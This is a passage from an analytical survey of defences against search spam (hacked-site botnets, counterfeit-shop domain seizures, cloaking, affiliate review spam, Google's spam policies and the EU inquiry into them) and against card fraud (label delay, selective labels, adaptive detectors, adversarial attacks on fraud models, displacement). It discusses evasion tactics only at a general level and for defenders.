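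This explanation is convincing for the hacked sites, but the operator faced more pressure in the search results. Google put warnings on many of his results within a couple of days, and most of the sites that sent people to scams did so for less than a week. The researchers also measured turnover from October 2011 to June 2012, after the operation's best months, when defenders had less reason to act against it.

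Those best months were April to June 2011. On 24 April, the botnet supplied 3,041 of the 4,426 poisoned results the researchers found for trending searches. During the April surge, the number of the botnet's poisoned results for the same searches nearly tripled within 24 hours of first appearing, while Google took more than 48 hours to start counteracting them. Most people who clicked ended up at fake antivirus programs, which pretend to find viruses and charge to remove them.

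That summer, the FBI moved against the fake-antivirus business. From July to October, the botnet's pages still appeared in search results, but hardly any of them redirected visitors. The operator looked for other income by sending some visitors to pages that infected their computers and others to sellers of cheap software. He had long sold his Mac and Linux traffic to a pay-per-click advertising network, and from August he sold it his Windows traffic too. None of this brought activity back to its earlier level, and in December the redirects stopped.

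Wang and colleagues conclude that cutting off a spammer's income seems to work much better than cleaning up his sites. Their evidence is that one operator's activity collapsed around the time the FBI acted, but the number of active results had already fallen far from its April peak before then. He still had plenty of hacked sites when his activity collapsed, so a shortage of sites can't have been the reason.

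### Counterfeit shops and their spare domains

*Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014), a larger study by some of the same researchers, tested several kinds of intervention against search spam for counterfeit goods. It covered 16 markets, such as Louis Vuitton bags and Beats headphones. From November 2013 to July 2014, the researchers ran 100 searches a day in each market and checked the top 100 results. They found 2.7 million poisoned results, which led through about 27,000 "doorway" sites, many of them hacked, to 7,484 shops. A classifier trained on the pages' code assigned 58% of the poisoned results to 52 campaigns. In the five worst-hit markets, between 31% and 42% of the top 100 results were poisoned at some point.

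To see whether interventions hurt sales, the researchers placed 1,408 test orders at 290 shops and compared the order numbers. If one test order is numbered 5,000 and another a week later is numbered 5,071, customers placed at most 70 orders in between. The true figure may be lower because shops assigned order numbers before customers paid.

In the four campaigns the researchers examined most closely, orders tended to rise and fall with the number of poisoned results. The largest campaign lost most of its results in mid-December 2013. Its orders slowed soon afterwards, and its shops stopped processing purchases. This suggests that demotion can work, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the pages, Google's warnings had put customers off, or the operator had stopped promoting the pages. Another campaign had almost no results in the top 10 for most of March 2014 but hundreds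 in the top 100, and its orders held steady, so pushing spam off the first page may not be enough.

Google's warning labels did little. Google marked some results with "This site may be hacked", but people could still click through. Only 2.5% of the poisoned results had the label, partly because Google usually labelled only a site's home page, while the spam was often on other pages. Labelling every poisoned result from the same sites would have raised the number of labelled results from 68,193 to 102,104, still under 4% of the total. Google was also slow to add the labels. Where the researchers could measure the delay, doorways operated for an average of 13 to 32 days before Google labelled them.

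Brand owners went to court to seize the shops' domains. Two firms that do this for brands seized almost 40,000 domains in about two and a half years. But the researchers saw only 290 of the 7,484 shops they studied seized, or 3.9%, and those shops had been visible in search results for seven to ten weeks on average. A new domain costs a few dollars, while seizing one through the courts can cost 50 to 100 times as much. Brands therefore usually grouped domains into batches of hundreds or thousands before seizing them, which gave each shop more time to sell. One fake handbag the researchers mention costs as little as $20 to make and sells for $250, so the profit from one sale could pay for twenty or more new domains.

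Many operators had replacement shops ready. After 187 of the 290 seizures, they pointed their doorways to a new shop. This took an average of 7 days after one firm's seizures and 15 days after the other's. The firms later seized 81 of the replacements. One campaign redirected the customers of its seized British Abercrombie shop within 24 hours, and its other shops sold as steadily as before. A counterfeit Chanel shop had already moved to its second domain when a brand owner seized the first. Seizing the doorways instead would have hurt the innocent owners of hacked sites.

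The operators also found a form of cloaking that avoided existing checks. Detectors looked for pages that redirected visitors or sent them different content from what the crawler received. With the new method, a doorway often sent the same page to both, and a script in the page opened the counterfeit shop in a frame that filled the whole window. A crawler that didn't run scripts received only the keyword-stuffed page underneath. To catch this, a detector has to load each page in a complete browser, which takes a lot of computing power at web scale. It also has to distinguish the shop's frame from the many frames that hold ordinary advertisements. Googlebot now runs scripts, so this trick should be harder to use today.

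Wang and colleagues recommend that defenders work faster, identifying whole campaigns and acting against all of their infrastructure. Many campaigns sold several brands, so a campaign that lost its Louis Vuitton shops could send the same visitors to a shop selling boots. Payment services may be harder to replace than domains. The researchers bought from 16 shops, and all the payments went through three banks, two in China and one in South Korea, but they didn't test what would happen if the banks refused the shops' business.

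### Product reviews between updates

Much of what annoys people in search results is legal, such as a page recommending ten vacuum cleaners its author has never used. The page's owner earns a commission when a reader follows one of its *affiliate links* to a shop and buys something. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked search results for product reviews for about a year.

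They ran 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They collected the top 20 results once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they also ran the queries on ChatNoir, a simple research engine that ranks a fixed collection of popular pages by their text.

| Source | Pages with affiliate links |
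|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% |
| Bing | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| ChatNoir | 18% |
| ChatNoir's whole collection | 2.35% |

The last row isn't a fair comparison because it includes pages unrelated to products, so ChatNoir's 18% is more useful. It suggests that affiliate pages do well on commercial engines partly because their owners optimise for those engines, though ChatNoir also searches a smaller set of pages. Affiliate links aren't proof of spam, since publications that carefully test products also use them.

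Pages in higher positions had more affiliate links on average, with a correlation of almost 1 across the 20 positions. But averaging over millions of results hides most of the variation between pages, and the number of links on a page is a poor predictor of its rank. Affiliate reviews also used a less varied vocabulary, which the researchers treat as a strong sign of lower quality. That conclusion seems too confident, because longer texts repeat more words and the higher-ranking pages were longer.

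Google made eleven substantial ranking updates in this period. Updates in August and September 2022 removed several spam sites from its results, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages dropped sharply. Updates in February and April 2023 had smaller effects. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered. The researchers call the gains mostly short-lived but don't say exactly how long they lasted. The updates with a visible effect were two to five months apart.

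Spammers seem to have treated their sites as disposable, much as the counterfeiters treated their domains. Some sites began with plausible reviews and later switched to mass-produced lists copied from Amazon. Others had once been genuine, and the researchers think their owners probably sold them or lost them to hijackers. Most of the review-spam sites were defunct by the end of the study.

The study found somewhat less affiliate spam in Google's results at the end than at the beginning, so despite its title, it doesn't show that Google got worse. Vocabulary did become less varied on all three engines. Bing reduced the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70% between February and August 2023. The data begin in 2022, so they can't show whether results were better ten years earlier. Google replied that the study covered only product reviews and didn't reflect its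 overall search quality. It also pointed out that the study had found it improving and doing better than other search engines. Both points are fair, but a defender should still worry about product reviews, because a high rank earns money most directly there.

### From the 2024 policies to the 2026 updates

In March 2024, Google announced three new spam policies, which covered some of the tactics Bevendorff and colleagues had seen. The policy on *scaled content abuse* forbids publishing large numbers of unhelpful pages mainly to rank, whether people or software write them. The one on *expired domain abuse* forbids buying a lapsed domain so that its old reputation helps low-value content rank. The third, on *site reputation abuse*, forbids publishing someone else's content on a trusted site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking, as when an outside company runs a page of discount codes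 on a newspaper's website.

These policies define spam by its purpose. A spammer can't get round the first one by switching between human writers and a language model, as he might with a rule against automatic text. But a crawler can't measure purpose, so enforcement depends on indirect signs or human judgement, and both can be wrong.

Google first enforced the site reputation policy through manual actions, which are penalties that a human reviewer applies to part or all of a site. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) reports that enforcement began in the US in May 2024 but did not reach many European sites until January 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) cites a German blogger who noticed that news sites had dropped out of the top results for a discount code search.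 This observation covers only one search on one day, but it is the kind of change one would expect from enforcement.

Google also tried to anticipate what publishers would do next. *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) explains that moving the offending content to another folder or subdomain of the same site doesn't solve the problem. Google may treat the move as an attempt to get around the policy and take broader action against the site. Moving the content to another established site does solve the problem for the first site, but the second site may then be violating the policy.

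Google announced four spam updates, which improve its systems for detecting policy violations, between March and September 2026. The first took 19.5 hours, according to *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion* (Rijo, 2026). The second began on 24 June. *Google August 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the third on 18 August. The fourth began on 24 September and took 13 days and 16 hours, the longest of the year according to *Google Completes September 2026 Spam Update After Nearly 14 Days* (Southern, 2026).

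A spammer can learn more from a short update than from a long one. If his page falls during a 19-hour update, the update is very probably the cause, but over two weeks there is more time for other causes. The June and August updates began 55 days apart, and the August and September ones 37 days apart. If spam recovers between updates, as it did in the product-review study, shorter gaps give it less time to do so. But Google describes spam updates as notable improvements to systems that run constantly, so the announced dates are only a rough guide to how often its defences change.

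In these announcements, Google said little more than when each update started and ended, how long it was expected to take, and that it applied worldwide and in every language. Claims about an update's size usually come from SEO consultants and companies that track pages' daily rankings for a sample of queries. Their tools can show that rankings moved a lot, but not whether the pages that fell were spam. Consultants who sell help with recovery also have a reason to make an update sound dramatic. Schwartz's warning that the August update might cause "collateral damage" was apparently his own view, not Google's.

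### What Google's spam figures count

Google's own figures are hard to interpret. It reported finding five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021. The number could have risen because its detector improved, because there was more spam, or because Google counted more kinds of site as spam. In 2024, it said its March changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. This comes closer to measuring what users see, but Google decided what counted as low quality and didn't publish the data.

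The claim that more than 99% of search visits in 2022 were free of spam can be true even if some searches are full of it. If one visit in 200 came from a search for a heavily targeted luxury brand, and a third of those visits led to spam, those spam visits would make up only about 0.17% of all visits. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the overall figure about the queries that spammers care about most.

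These figures don't measure how long a spam page ranked before Google caught it, how often its operator came back with a new one, or how many legitimate sites Google mistook for spam. If there were ten million legitimate sites and Google wrongly demoted one in a thousand, it would hurt 10,000 site owners, yet it could still report catching a record amount of spam.

### Disputes over demoted sites

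Outsiders can rarely prove that Google has demoted a site by mistake. HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, complained in 2024 that it had lost most of its visitors from Google while large publishers with weaker reviews ranked above it. Its owners had a plausible case but no way to check it, because Google doesn't explain automatic demotions. Manual actions are easier to contest because Google notifies the owner and accepts reconsideration requests. This may be why the largest dispute is about manual actions, even if automatic systems make more mistakes.

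On 13 November 2025, the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether Google's site reputation policy treated publishers unfairly under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms. Euronews' *Brussels to probe Google for allegedly demoting news in search results* (2025) reported that the Commission had found "indications" that Google demoted news sites that carried promotional content from other companies. The Commission considers such content a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025). A breach of the law can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

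Google and the publishers both have reasonable arguments. A newspaper's reputation for reporting is poor evidence about a page of discount codes run by another company, so Google is right not to let the page benefit from it. But a publisher may choose its partners carefully and offer readers a useful service, and a manual action by Google could remove that section from search almost overnight. Google also sells advertising next to many of the same results, so it isn't a neutral judge of how publishers should make money.

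From 30 August 2026, manual actions under Google's site reputation abuse policy no longer lower a page's rank for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, cites a Reuters report that the change was meant to settle the inquiry. Google may instead separate the affected section from the rest of the site so that, over time, it ranks on its own merits, according to the announcement quoted in *The Same Penalized Page Ranks in Paris and Vanishes in New York*. Google also rewrote the policy and, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy* describes, added four factors for identifying abuse.

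Google warned in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that applying the law too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results. But separating a section seems more precise than demoting it, because the section loses a reputation it didn't earn but can still rank well if it's useful. The weakness, as with ignored links, is that a publisher who gets caught loses only the unfair advantage, and may keep it for a while before the separation takes effect.

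Rijo (2026) points out in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that the new rule depends on where the searcher is, not where the site is based, so a page missing from results in Boston can still rank in Berlin. Researchers could use this to compare the two remedies on the same pages at the same time. If the separated sections soon fall to low positions in Europe as well, the harsher penalty probably wasn't needed to keep them out of the top results.

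## Updating a fraud detector when the labels arrive late

A bank often can't tell whether a payment was fraudulent until the cardholder notices it and complains, whereas a search engine can inspect a suspicious page at any time. *Verification latency* is the delay between a decision and the arrival of its true label, and in card fraud it often lasts weeks.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT-Seq*, published rare figures on this delay from the payments company Ant International. They took payments made in April and May 2026 and looked in late October at how long the fraud reports had taken to arrive:

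| Days after the payment | Share of fraud reports received |
|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% |
| 60 | 85.7% |
| 90 | 93.9% |
| 120 | 98.3% |

These figures leave out frauds that nobody reported.

With delays like Ant's, a bank that treated undisputed payments as genuine after 30 days would at first mislabel about a third of the frauds that customers eventually reported. Waiting 90 days would reduce this to about 6%, but the newest payments in the training data would be three months old.

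### The first two months of a new fraud pattern

Suppose a fraud ring starts to make 20 payments a day of a kind that the bank's classifier gives low scores. Investigators check only the highest-scoring payments, so they never look at these. The bank retrains its classifier every 30 days and uses payments once they are 30 days old. If customers report fraud as quickly as Ant's do, and the reports arrive steadily between the dates in the table, this happens:

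| Day | Frauds so far | Reported so far | Labelled as fraud in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 600 | about 200 | 13 |
| 60 | 1,200 | about 650 | about 470 |

On day 30, only the payments from the ring's first day are old enough to use. The new training data contain 13 examples of the pattern labelled as fraud and 7 labelled as genuine, probably too few to learn from. The classifier trained on day 60 has a much better chance of learning the pattern, but by then the ring has made 1,200 payments and may be about to change its method.

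The bank could add each fraud to the training data as soon as a customer reports it, and would then have about 200 examples on day 30. It can't do the same with genuine payments, because a recent payment without a complaint may be a fraud that nobody has noticed yet. If the bank combines recent frauds with old genuine payments, the classifier may learn to flag anything typical of the latest month, such as payments to a newly opened shop.

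The bank also finds out late how well its classifier is doing. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time before the labels arrive a "blind period" and estimates that a company may need six months or longer to confirm a problem it suspects.

### Payments that never get a label

Some labels never arrive. If a bank blocks a payment, no money moves and the cardholder has nothing to dispute, so the bank may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent, a problem known as *selective labels*.

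*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes ordinary label delay from delay that biases accuracy estimates. If the arrival of a label doesn't depend on the classifier's decision or on the label itself, a bank's estimate of its classifier's accuracy is only out of date. If it depends on either, the estimate is biased. In card payments it depends on both, because blocking a payment removes its label, and because a fraud is labeled when someone complains, while a genuine payment is labeled when no one does.

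Suppose a bank blocks 100 purchases at one online shop, of which 60 are fraudulent and 40 are genuine. If the bank labels all 100 as fraud, the 40 wrong labels train the next classifier to give the shop's customers even higher fraud scores. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes this practice as a source of errors that affect each later model. If the bank instead leaves the blocked purchases out of the training data, the next classifier has no examples of fraud at this shop and may start to let it through.

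A random audit avoids both errors. If the bank lets through 5 of the 100 purchases, chosen at random, it can expect about 3 to be fraudulent and estimate that about 60% of the blocked purchases are fraudulent. The estimate is unbiased but very rough with so few purchases, and the bank has to let about three frauds through to get it.

Ant ran a much larger test of this kind on payments to small and medium-sized businesses. For eight weeks in the summer of 2026, three competing models scored these payments without blocking any, so that Ant could compare the scores with later fraud reports. Blocking payments would have prevented many of the reports needed to show that the best model worked. The new model placed 29.8% of the frauds among the 0.5% of payments it scored as riskiest, compared with 16.5% and 7.4% for the other two.

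### Learning from investigators' answers

Investigators' answers are the one source of labels that arrives within a day or so. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues designed a method to make better use of them. It works as follows:

1. Investigators check 100 cards a day and label all the recent payments on each card.
2. The system trains one classifier only on these labels, using the last 15 days.
3. It trains a second classifier on eight full days of payments, the latest of them a week old. The researchers assume that all the true labels are known after a week.
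4. The next day, it scores each payment with the average of the two probabilities, P = ½P(investigators' labels) + ½P(delayed labels).
5. The 100 highest-scoring cards go to the investigators, and their answers become new training data.

Both classifiers are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Pooling all the labels to train one classifier would give the payments from 100 cards little influence, because the data contain more than 160,000 payments a day. The payments from those cards are also an unusual sample, since investigators look only at payments that already seem risky.

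The researchers tested the method on two sets of online payments by European cardholders. The first has 21.8 million payments from September 2013 to January 2014, of which 0.19% were fraudulent. The second has 54.8 million from August 2014 to May 2015, of which 0.24% were fraudulent. In the table, alert precision is the share of flagged payments that were fraudulent. The last two columns show how many of the 100 cards checked each day had been used for fraud.

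| Training data | Alert precision, 2013–14 | Alert precision, 2014–15 | Cards, 2013–14 | Cards, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers, averaged | 0.75 | 0.77 | 35 | 37 |
| Investigators' labels only | 0.73 | 0.73 | 32 | 32 |
| All labels pooled | 0.54 | 0.61 | 22 | 25 |
| Delayed labels only | 0.50 | 0.57 | 21 | 25 |
| True labels for every payment of the past week | 0.58 | 0.63 | 25 | 30 |

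In the later dataset, investigators making the same number of phone calls would have found 12 more compromised cards a day with the averaged classifiers than with the pooled one.

The averaged classifiers did better than the ideal classifier in the last row, which uses labels no bank could have. This is probably because investigators need help telling fraud apart from genuine payments that look like fraud, and their own past cases are the best examples of this narrow problem. The classifier trained only on investigators' labels was much worse at ranking payments in general. In 2014–15, it scored a random fraud above a random genuine payment 87% of the time, compared with 96% for the ideal classifier.

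Updating a classifier with late labels alone helped little. In a second test, the researchers assumed a 15-day delay and trained on more days of data. In the 2014–15 data, a classifier updated daily with delayed labels found 24 compromised cards per 100 checked, compared with 23 for one never updated and 38 for the averaged classifiers. In the 2013–14 data, daily updates helped more, raising the number from 20 to 24.

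Alert precision for the classifier trained on investigators' labels fell from 0.73 to 0.68 in the later dataset and to 0.59 in the earlier one with importance weighting, a standard way to correct for an unrepresentative sample. The method gives more weight to the kinds of payment investigators rarely check, so a payment with a 50% chance of being checked counts only 1/500 as much as one with a 0.1% chance. This reduces the influence of suspicious payments, which are the most likely to be checked and matter most here. The test also used a different version of random forests, which may account for part of the fall.

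The method is weak against the fraud ring in the earlier example. The ring's payments get low scores, so investigators don't label them, and the system has to learn the pattern from customers' complaints. Even then, averaging the two classifiers' scores may keep the payments from triggering alerts. If the classifier trained on delayed labels gives one of these payments a probability of 0.95 and the other classifier gives it 0.2, the average is 0.575, while actual alerts had averages very close to 1. Once a few of the ring's payments reach investigators, the system can learn from them the next day. The method therefore probably does more to speed up the response to a pattern investigators have started to find than to speed up its first discovery.

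The assumed delays of 7 and 15 days are also short compared with Ant's figures. Because the data was historical, the fraudsters in it couldn't react to the new method.

### Reweighting fraud indicators at Amazon

FraudFox, a system that Amazon uses on its orders, can learn from each label as it arrives. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, start with several existing risk scores and combine them in a weighted sum, which they convert into a probability of fraud. When an order's true label arrives, the system adjusts the weights:

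new weights = old weights + K × (true label − predicted probability)

The true label is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest order. If the system gave a fraudulent order a 0.2 probability of fraud, the error is 0.8, and the risk scores that were high for this order generally gain weight. If it gave the order a probability of 0.9, the error is only 0.1, and the weights hardly change. K comes from the Kalman filter, a method engineers also use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. K is larger when the system is less certain of its current weights.

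Two additions are meant to help the system keep up with fraudsters who change tactics. The first reduces the influence of old labels by making each update larger and keeping the system's uncertainty higher. The second gives more weight to orders near the boundary between those Amazon passes and those it investigates. Butler and colleagues reason that fraudsters "poke" at the system until they find orders that just get through, so frauds should collect near this boundary. An order's weight is βe^(−αD), where D is its distance from the boundary and α and β are settings. With α = 2 and β = 1, an order at a distance of 1 has about 14% of the weight of an order on the boundary.

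The boundary itself depends on the price. Let v be the price, m the profit margin, d the share of the price that Amazon loses if it passes a fraud, c the cost of an investigation, and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. Comparing the expected profit from each choice shows that it should pass an order if the probability of fraud is below

(c + f + mv) / ((m + d)v + f).

Suppose the margin is 10%, a missed fraud costs 90% of the price, an investigation costs $5 and an annoyed customer costs $10. Amazon should then pass a $50 order if the probability of fraud is below 33%, but a $500 order only if it is below 13%. A fraudster who can't lower his fraud score may therefore get through by ordering something cheaper.

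FraudFox has been used at Amazon, but the public evidence for it is thin. Butler and colleagues show a graph of lower fraud losses with the system than without it, but don't give the amounts. They also simulated two risk scores, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, and swapped their reliability partway through. FraudFox recovered from the swap, and did so faster when it gave old data less weight. The simulation confirms that the mathematics works, but the swap was not a response to anything FraudFox did. They report no test of whether the extra weight near the boundary helps. FraudFox still has to wait for each label, so it shortens only the time between the label's arrival and the system's update.

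### Testing new rules on past errors

A system that reacts quickly to a few recent frauds can easily overreact. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a system meant to prevent this, tested on data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. A language model reads each payment along with the customer's recent transactions and rates the payment's risk from 1 to 5. The system blocks payments rated 4 or 5.

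Once a week, a language model also analyzes the system's past errors and suggests features and limits for new rules. It uses only payments whose true labels have had time to arrive. An ordinary program builds rules from these suggestions and tests them on past payments. The rules can change only borderline decisions, by blocking a payment at level 3 or releasing one at level 4.

Before admitting a new blocking rule, the program makes a cautious estimate of the share of fraud among the additional payments the rule would block. This estimate must be at least 15% higher than the system's current precision. If current precision is 40%, for example, the estimate must be at least 46%. If a rule would block 10 more payments and 6 are fraudulent, the estimate is only 44%, and the program rejects it. If a rule would block 20 more and 12 are fraudulent, the proportion is the same but the estimate is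 49%, so the rule passes this check. The program admits at most five rules a week and later removes those that stop working.

Selective labels make it harder to test rules that release payments, because the system has no outcomes for the payments it blocked. It uses level 3 payments as a stand-in, since these went through and have known outcomes. The test data included the true outcome of every payment, and a version of the system with access to these outcomes chose a very similar release rule.

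Tan and colleagues replayed nine weeks of data with 16,140 payments, 813 of them fraudulent. The fraud rate is high because they kept every fraud and only a sample of the genuine payments. They assumed labels take two weeks to arrive. For comparison, they used CatBoost, a common method that builds many decision trees, with and without monthly retraining. The table shows the gain over CatBoost without retraining, in percentage points, when every system blocks 982 payments.

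| System | Precision | Recall | Recall in the week 8 burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, retrained monthly | +3.8 | +4.6 | +10.2 |
| SR-Fraud | +6.8 | +8.2 | +34.5 |

Over the whole period, SR-Fraud's recall was 3.7 points higher than the retrained CatBoost's, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.8 to 10.4).

The last column shows a more impressive result from week 8, when a coordinated attack produced 206 low-value frauds and SR-Fraud caught about 50 more of them than the retrained CatBoost did. The weekly learning can't explain this, because that week's labels arrived only after the test had ended. At the systems' usual settings, the language model without any added rules achieved 38.4 points of SR-Fraud's 41.7-point gain during the attack. It apparently recognised the attack by comparing each payment with the customer's recent behaviour, which needs no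 new labels.

In the best-performing version, the weekly updates raised precision by only 0.4 points and recall by only 0.5, compared with keeping the initial rules throughout. They helped more with large frauds, raising the share of stolen money caught by 4.3 points. The checks on new rules seem more clearly worthwhile. When the language model instead wrote free-form notes to itself about past errors, it blocked between 15% and 41% of all payments, depending on the model.

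The fraudsters in this replay couldn't react to SR-Fraud either, and two weeks is again a short delay by Ant's standards.

Ant's own system, TRIDENT-Seq, reduces the problem of late labels by needing fewer of them. Han and colleagues first train a model on millions of payment histories without any fraud labels. They split each history in two, and the model learns to match the earlier part with the correct later part. The options have similar numbers and amounts of payments, so the model has to learn other details, such as how often people change cards. They then train it to detect fraud. In a digital wallet business, the model trained on 76 labelled frauds placed 27.8% of fraud in the 0.5% of payments it rated riskiest. The same kind of model without the first stage placed 10.4% there, even with all 732 labelled frauds. If this also holds for new fraud patterns, a bank could learn to recognise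 a new pattern from the first reports of it.

Between June and October 2026, Ant also randomly assigned about 28 million live payments to either this system or one of two others. This system's loss rate was 37.9% lower than that of the company's previous one. This is much stronger evidence than a replay, because real fraudsters could react. Some fraud reports on the latest payments had yet to arrive, but this affected all three systems. The experiment can't show how long the advantage will last, and fraudsters may have found it harder to adapt to any one system while facing three at once.

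### Why image-style attacks transfer poorly to payments

Most research on deliberate evasion concerns images. An attacker changes a picture of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, but a classifier that recognised the panda now labels it a gibbon. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* why the same techniques work poorly on payments. The table combines their points with some from a later paper by Lunghi and others, described below.

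| | Attack on an image classifier | Attack on a fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Many tries before the real attack | Each try is a real payment and may cost a card |
| Input | The attacker controls the whole image | The detector also uses the card's and shop's history |
| Answer | Immediate | The bank may approve a payment and block the card later |
| Target | Usually stays the same | The bank keeps retraining it |
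| Disguise | Must fool people too | Usually needs to fool only the automatic checks |

The card's history is particularly hard for a fraudster to get around. A €90 purchase may look normal on one card and suspicious on another whose owner never spends more than €20. A fraudster who has bought only the card number doesn't know which kind of card he has. Even if he knew what combination of average spending and payment frequency would get past the detector, he might not be able to produce it with any payment.

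The last row of the table shows an advantage for the fraudster. Investigators see only a tiny fraction of payments, so he doesn't have to make a payment look innocent to a person. A large supply of cards would also remove several of the obstacles, because he could use each card for a single test and finish before the bank retrained its detector. Retraining may even help him, since a system that gives extra weight to recent data is easier to poison. Lunghi and colleagues say nobody knows how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat.

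### Simulated fraudsters

In earlier studies of attacks on bank fraud detectors, the simulated fraudster could usually see the victim's past payments, for example because he had infected the victim's computer. Getting that access is much harder than buying a stolen card number. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) models a fraudster who needs less information. He knows some fixed features of the card and can choose some features of the payment, such as the amount, but can't see the card's history.

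The simulated fraudster uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. For each new card, it picks random values from a range for the features it controls, submits the payment, and gets a reward of 1 if the detector accepts it and 0 otherwise. It then shifts the range towards values that have worked. Because its attempts are limited, it must balance trying new kinds of payment against repeating one that already succeeds. The researchers found it effective on three datasets and against two fraud detection systems.

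The simulation omits one of the obstacles in the table because the fraudster gets correct feedback immediately after each payment. A real fraudster whose card fails the next day may not know which purchase caused it. The result is better read as a warning about what a well-supplied fraudster might do than as an estimate of current losses. In his doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) likewise concludes that standard attacks work poorly against fraud detectors but that attacks designed to target them are possible.

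Defenders can use simulated attacks for *adversarial training*, in which a classifier learns from altered frauds that it missed, as RAD does with spam. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to about 34 million online card payments from a payment network. This is difficult because changing one payment also changes features that the detector calculates from several payments. If a card has spent €1,200 in the past hour and the simulated fraudster reduces a payment from €100 to €50, the hourly total has to fall to €1,150. The researchers calculated some of these changes exactly and estimated others.

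They also gave each change a cost, based partly on interviews with fraud experts, and limited the total cost of an attack:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the internet address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, same type of card | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

With 500 random attempts per fraud, the simulated attacker got about 20% to 80% of frauds past the ordinary classifier, depending on the cost limit. Success rose sharply once the limit was high enough for him to change cards. Few real fraudsters could make 500 attempts for each payment they wanted to get through.

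Adversarial training prevented performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary classifier did no better than guessing, so the training was essential. But without an attack, the adversarially trained classifiers performed 4% to 7% worse than the ordinary one.

Adversarial training is worthwhile only if such attacks are common enough. Suppose the ordinary classifier loses 30% of its performance on frauds disguised in this way, and the adversarially trained one loses 4% to 7% on all frauds. Adversarial training then improves overall performance only if more than about 13% to 23% of frauds are disguised. This calculation is crude, and the true threshold is probably higher because the adversarially trained classifier also does somewhat worse under attack. Nobody has published the actual share of frauds that are disguised. Lunghi and colleagues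 warned in 2023 that a bank could leave itself exposed, or could permanently lose accuracy to prevent attacks that rarely happen.

Melo and colleagues didn't test their classifier on a real change in fraudsters' behaviour, and they say they would like to find a dataset that certainly contains one.

### Evidence from real fraudsters

The best public look at such behaviour comes from Ant. Han and colleagues examined 2,880 payment histories, which included evasion, "account warming" (building up ordinary-looking activity before committing fraud) and genuine histories that looked similar. In one group, mostly evasion cases and their genuine lookalikes, people who changed something after a response from the system tried the same merchant again 96% of the time, typically within five minutes. In most of the other histories, the figures were 71% and about 23 hours.

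In one case they describe in detail, a user who was refused tried again with a different card on the same device. After a second refusal, he changed both the card and the device, and the third attempt, two minutes after the first, succeeded. This is adversarial adaptation by a real person, though the researchers had to infer what he was thinking. The case also raises doubts about the costs in the simulation by Melo and colleagues, where changing the card had the highest cost. This user switched cards before anything else, perhaps because he had plenty of them. Melo and colleagues describe their costs as illustrative, and training a classifier with the wrong costs may protect it against the wrong attacks.

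Other evidence suggests that real fraudsters are less sophisticated than the simulated ones. The *FRAUD-RLA* paper cites earlier work in which most fraudsters didn't seem to consider the cardholder's habits before their first fraud with a stolen card. Lunghi's thesis includes what it calls the first quantitative model of fraudsters in the fraud detection literature. The model, based partly on real industrial data, shows limits to what fraudsters know about the cards they steal. Butler and colleagues say that fraudsters gather just below the decision boundary, but they illustrate this with a diagram rather than data.

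Little evidence is public, partly because banks rarely share payment records and don't want to teach fraudsters what works. Even a bank with full records would struggle to show that updating a detector changed the amount or type of fraud, because so much else changes at the same time. The Instagram experiment with paid follower services solved this problem by treating separate groups of accounts differently. A card issuer could similarly apply a new rule to a random half of its cards, but no such experiment on payments seems to be public.

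## How card fraud moves when one route is closed

A fraud-scoring model stops some uses of a stolen card. Banks and card networks can also redesign the payment so that a whole type of fraud no longer works. Criminals who relied on it may give up or find another way to steal. *Displacement* is the movement of abuse to another channel, target or method after one is closed, as when counterfeit shops reopened on new domains after a seizure. *Deterrence* lowers the total amount of abuse, because some people stop or never start. The same security measure can cause both displacement and deterrence.

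Suppose a new measure cuts fraud in shops from £100 million to £40 million a year, while online fraud rises from £100 million to £150 million. It looks as if £50 million of the missing £60 million has moved online. But if online shopping is growing so quickly that online fraud would have reached £130 million anyway, only £20 million has moved and £40 million has disappeared. In general,

share displaced = (actual − expected fraud elsewhere) / (expected − actual fraud on the closed route)

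where "expected" means what would have happened without the measure. Nobody can observe that, so every estimate of displacement depends on an assumption about it.

### Copied cards

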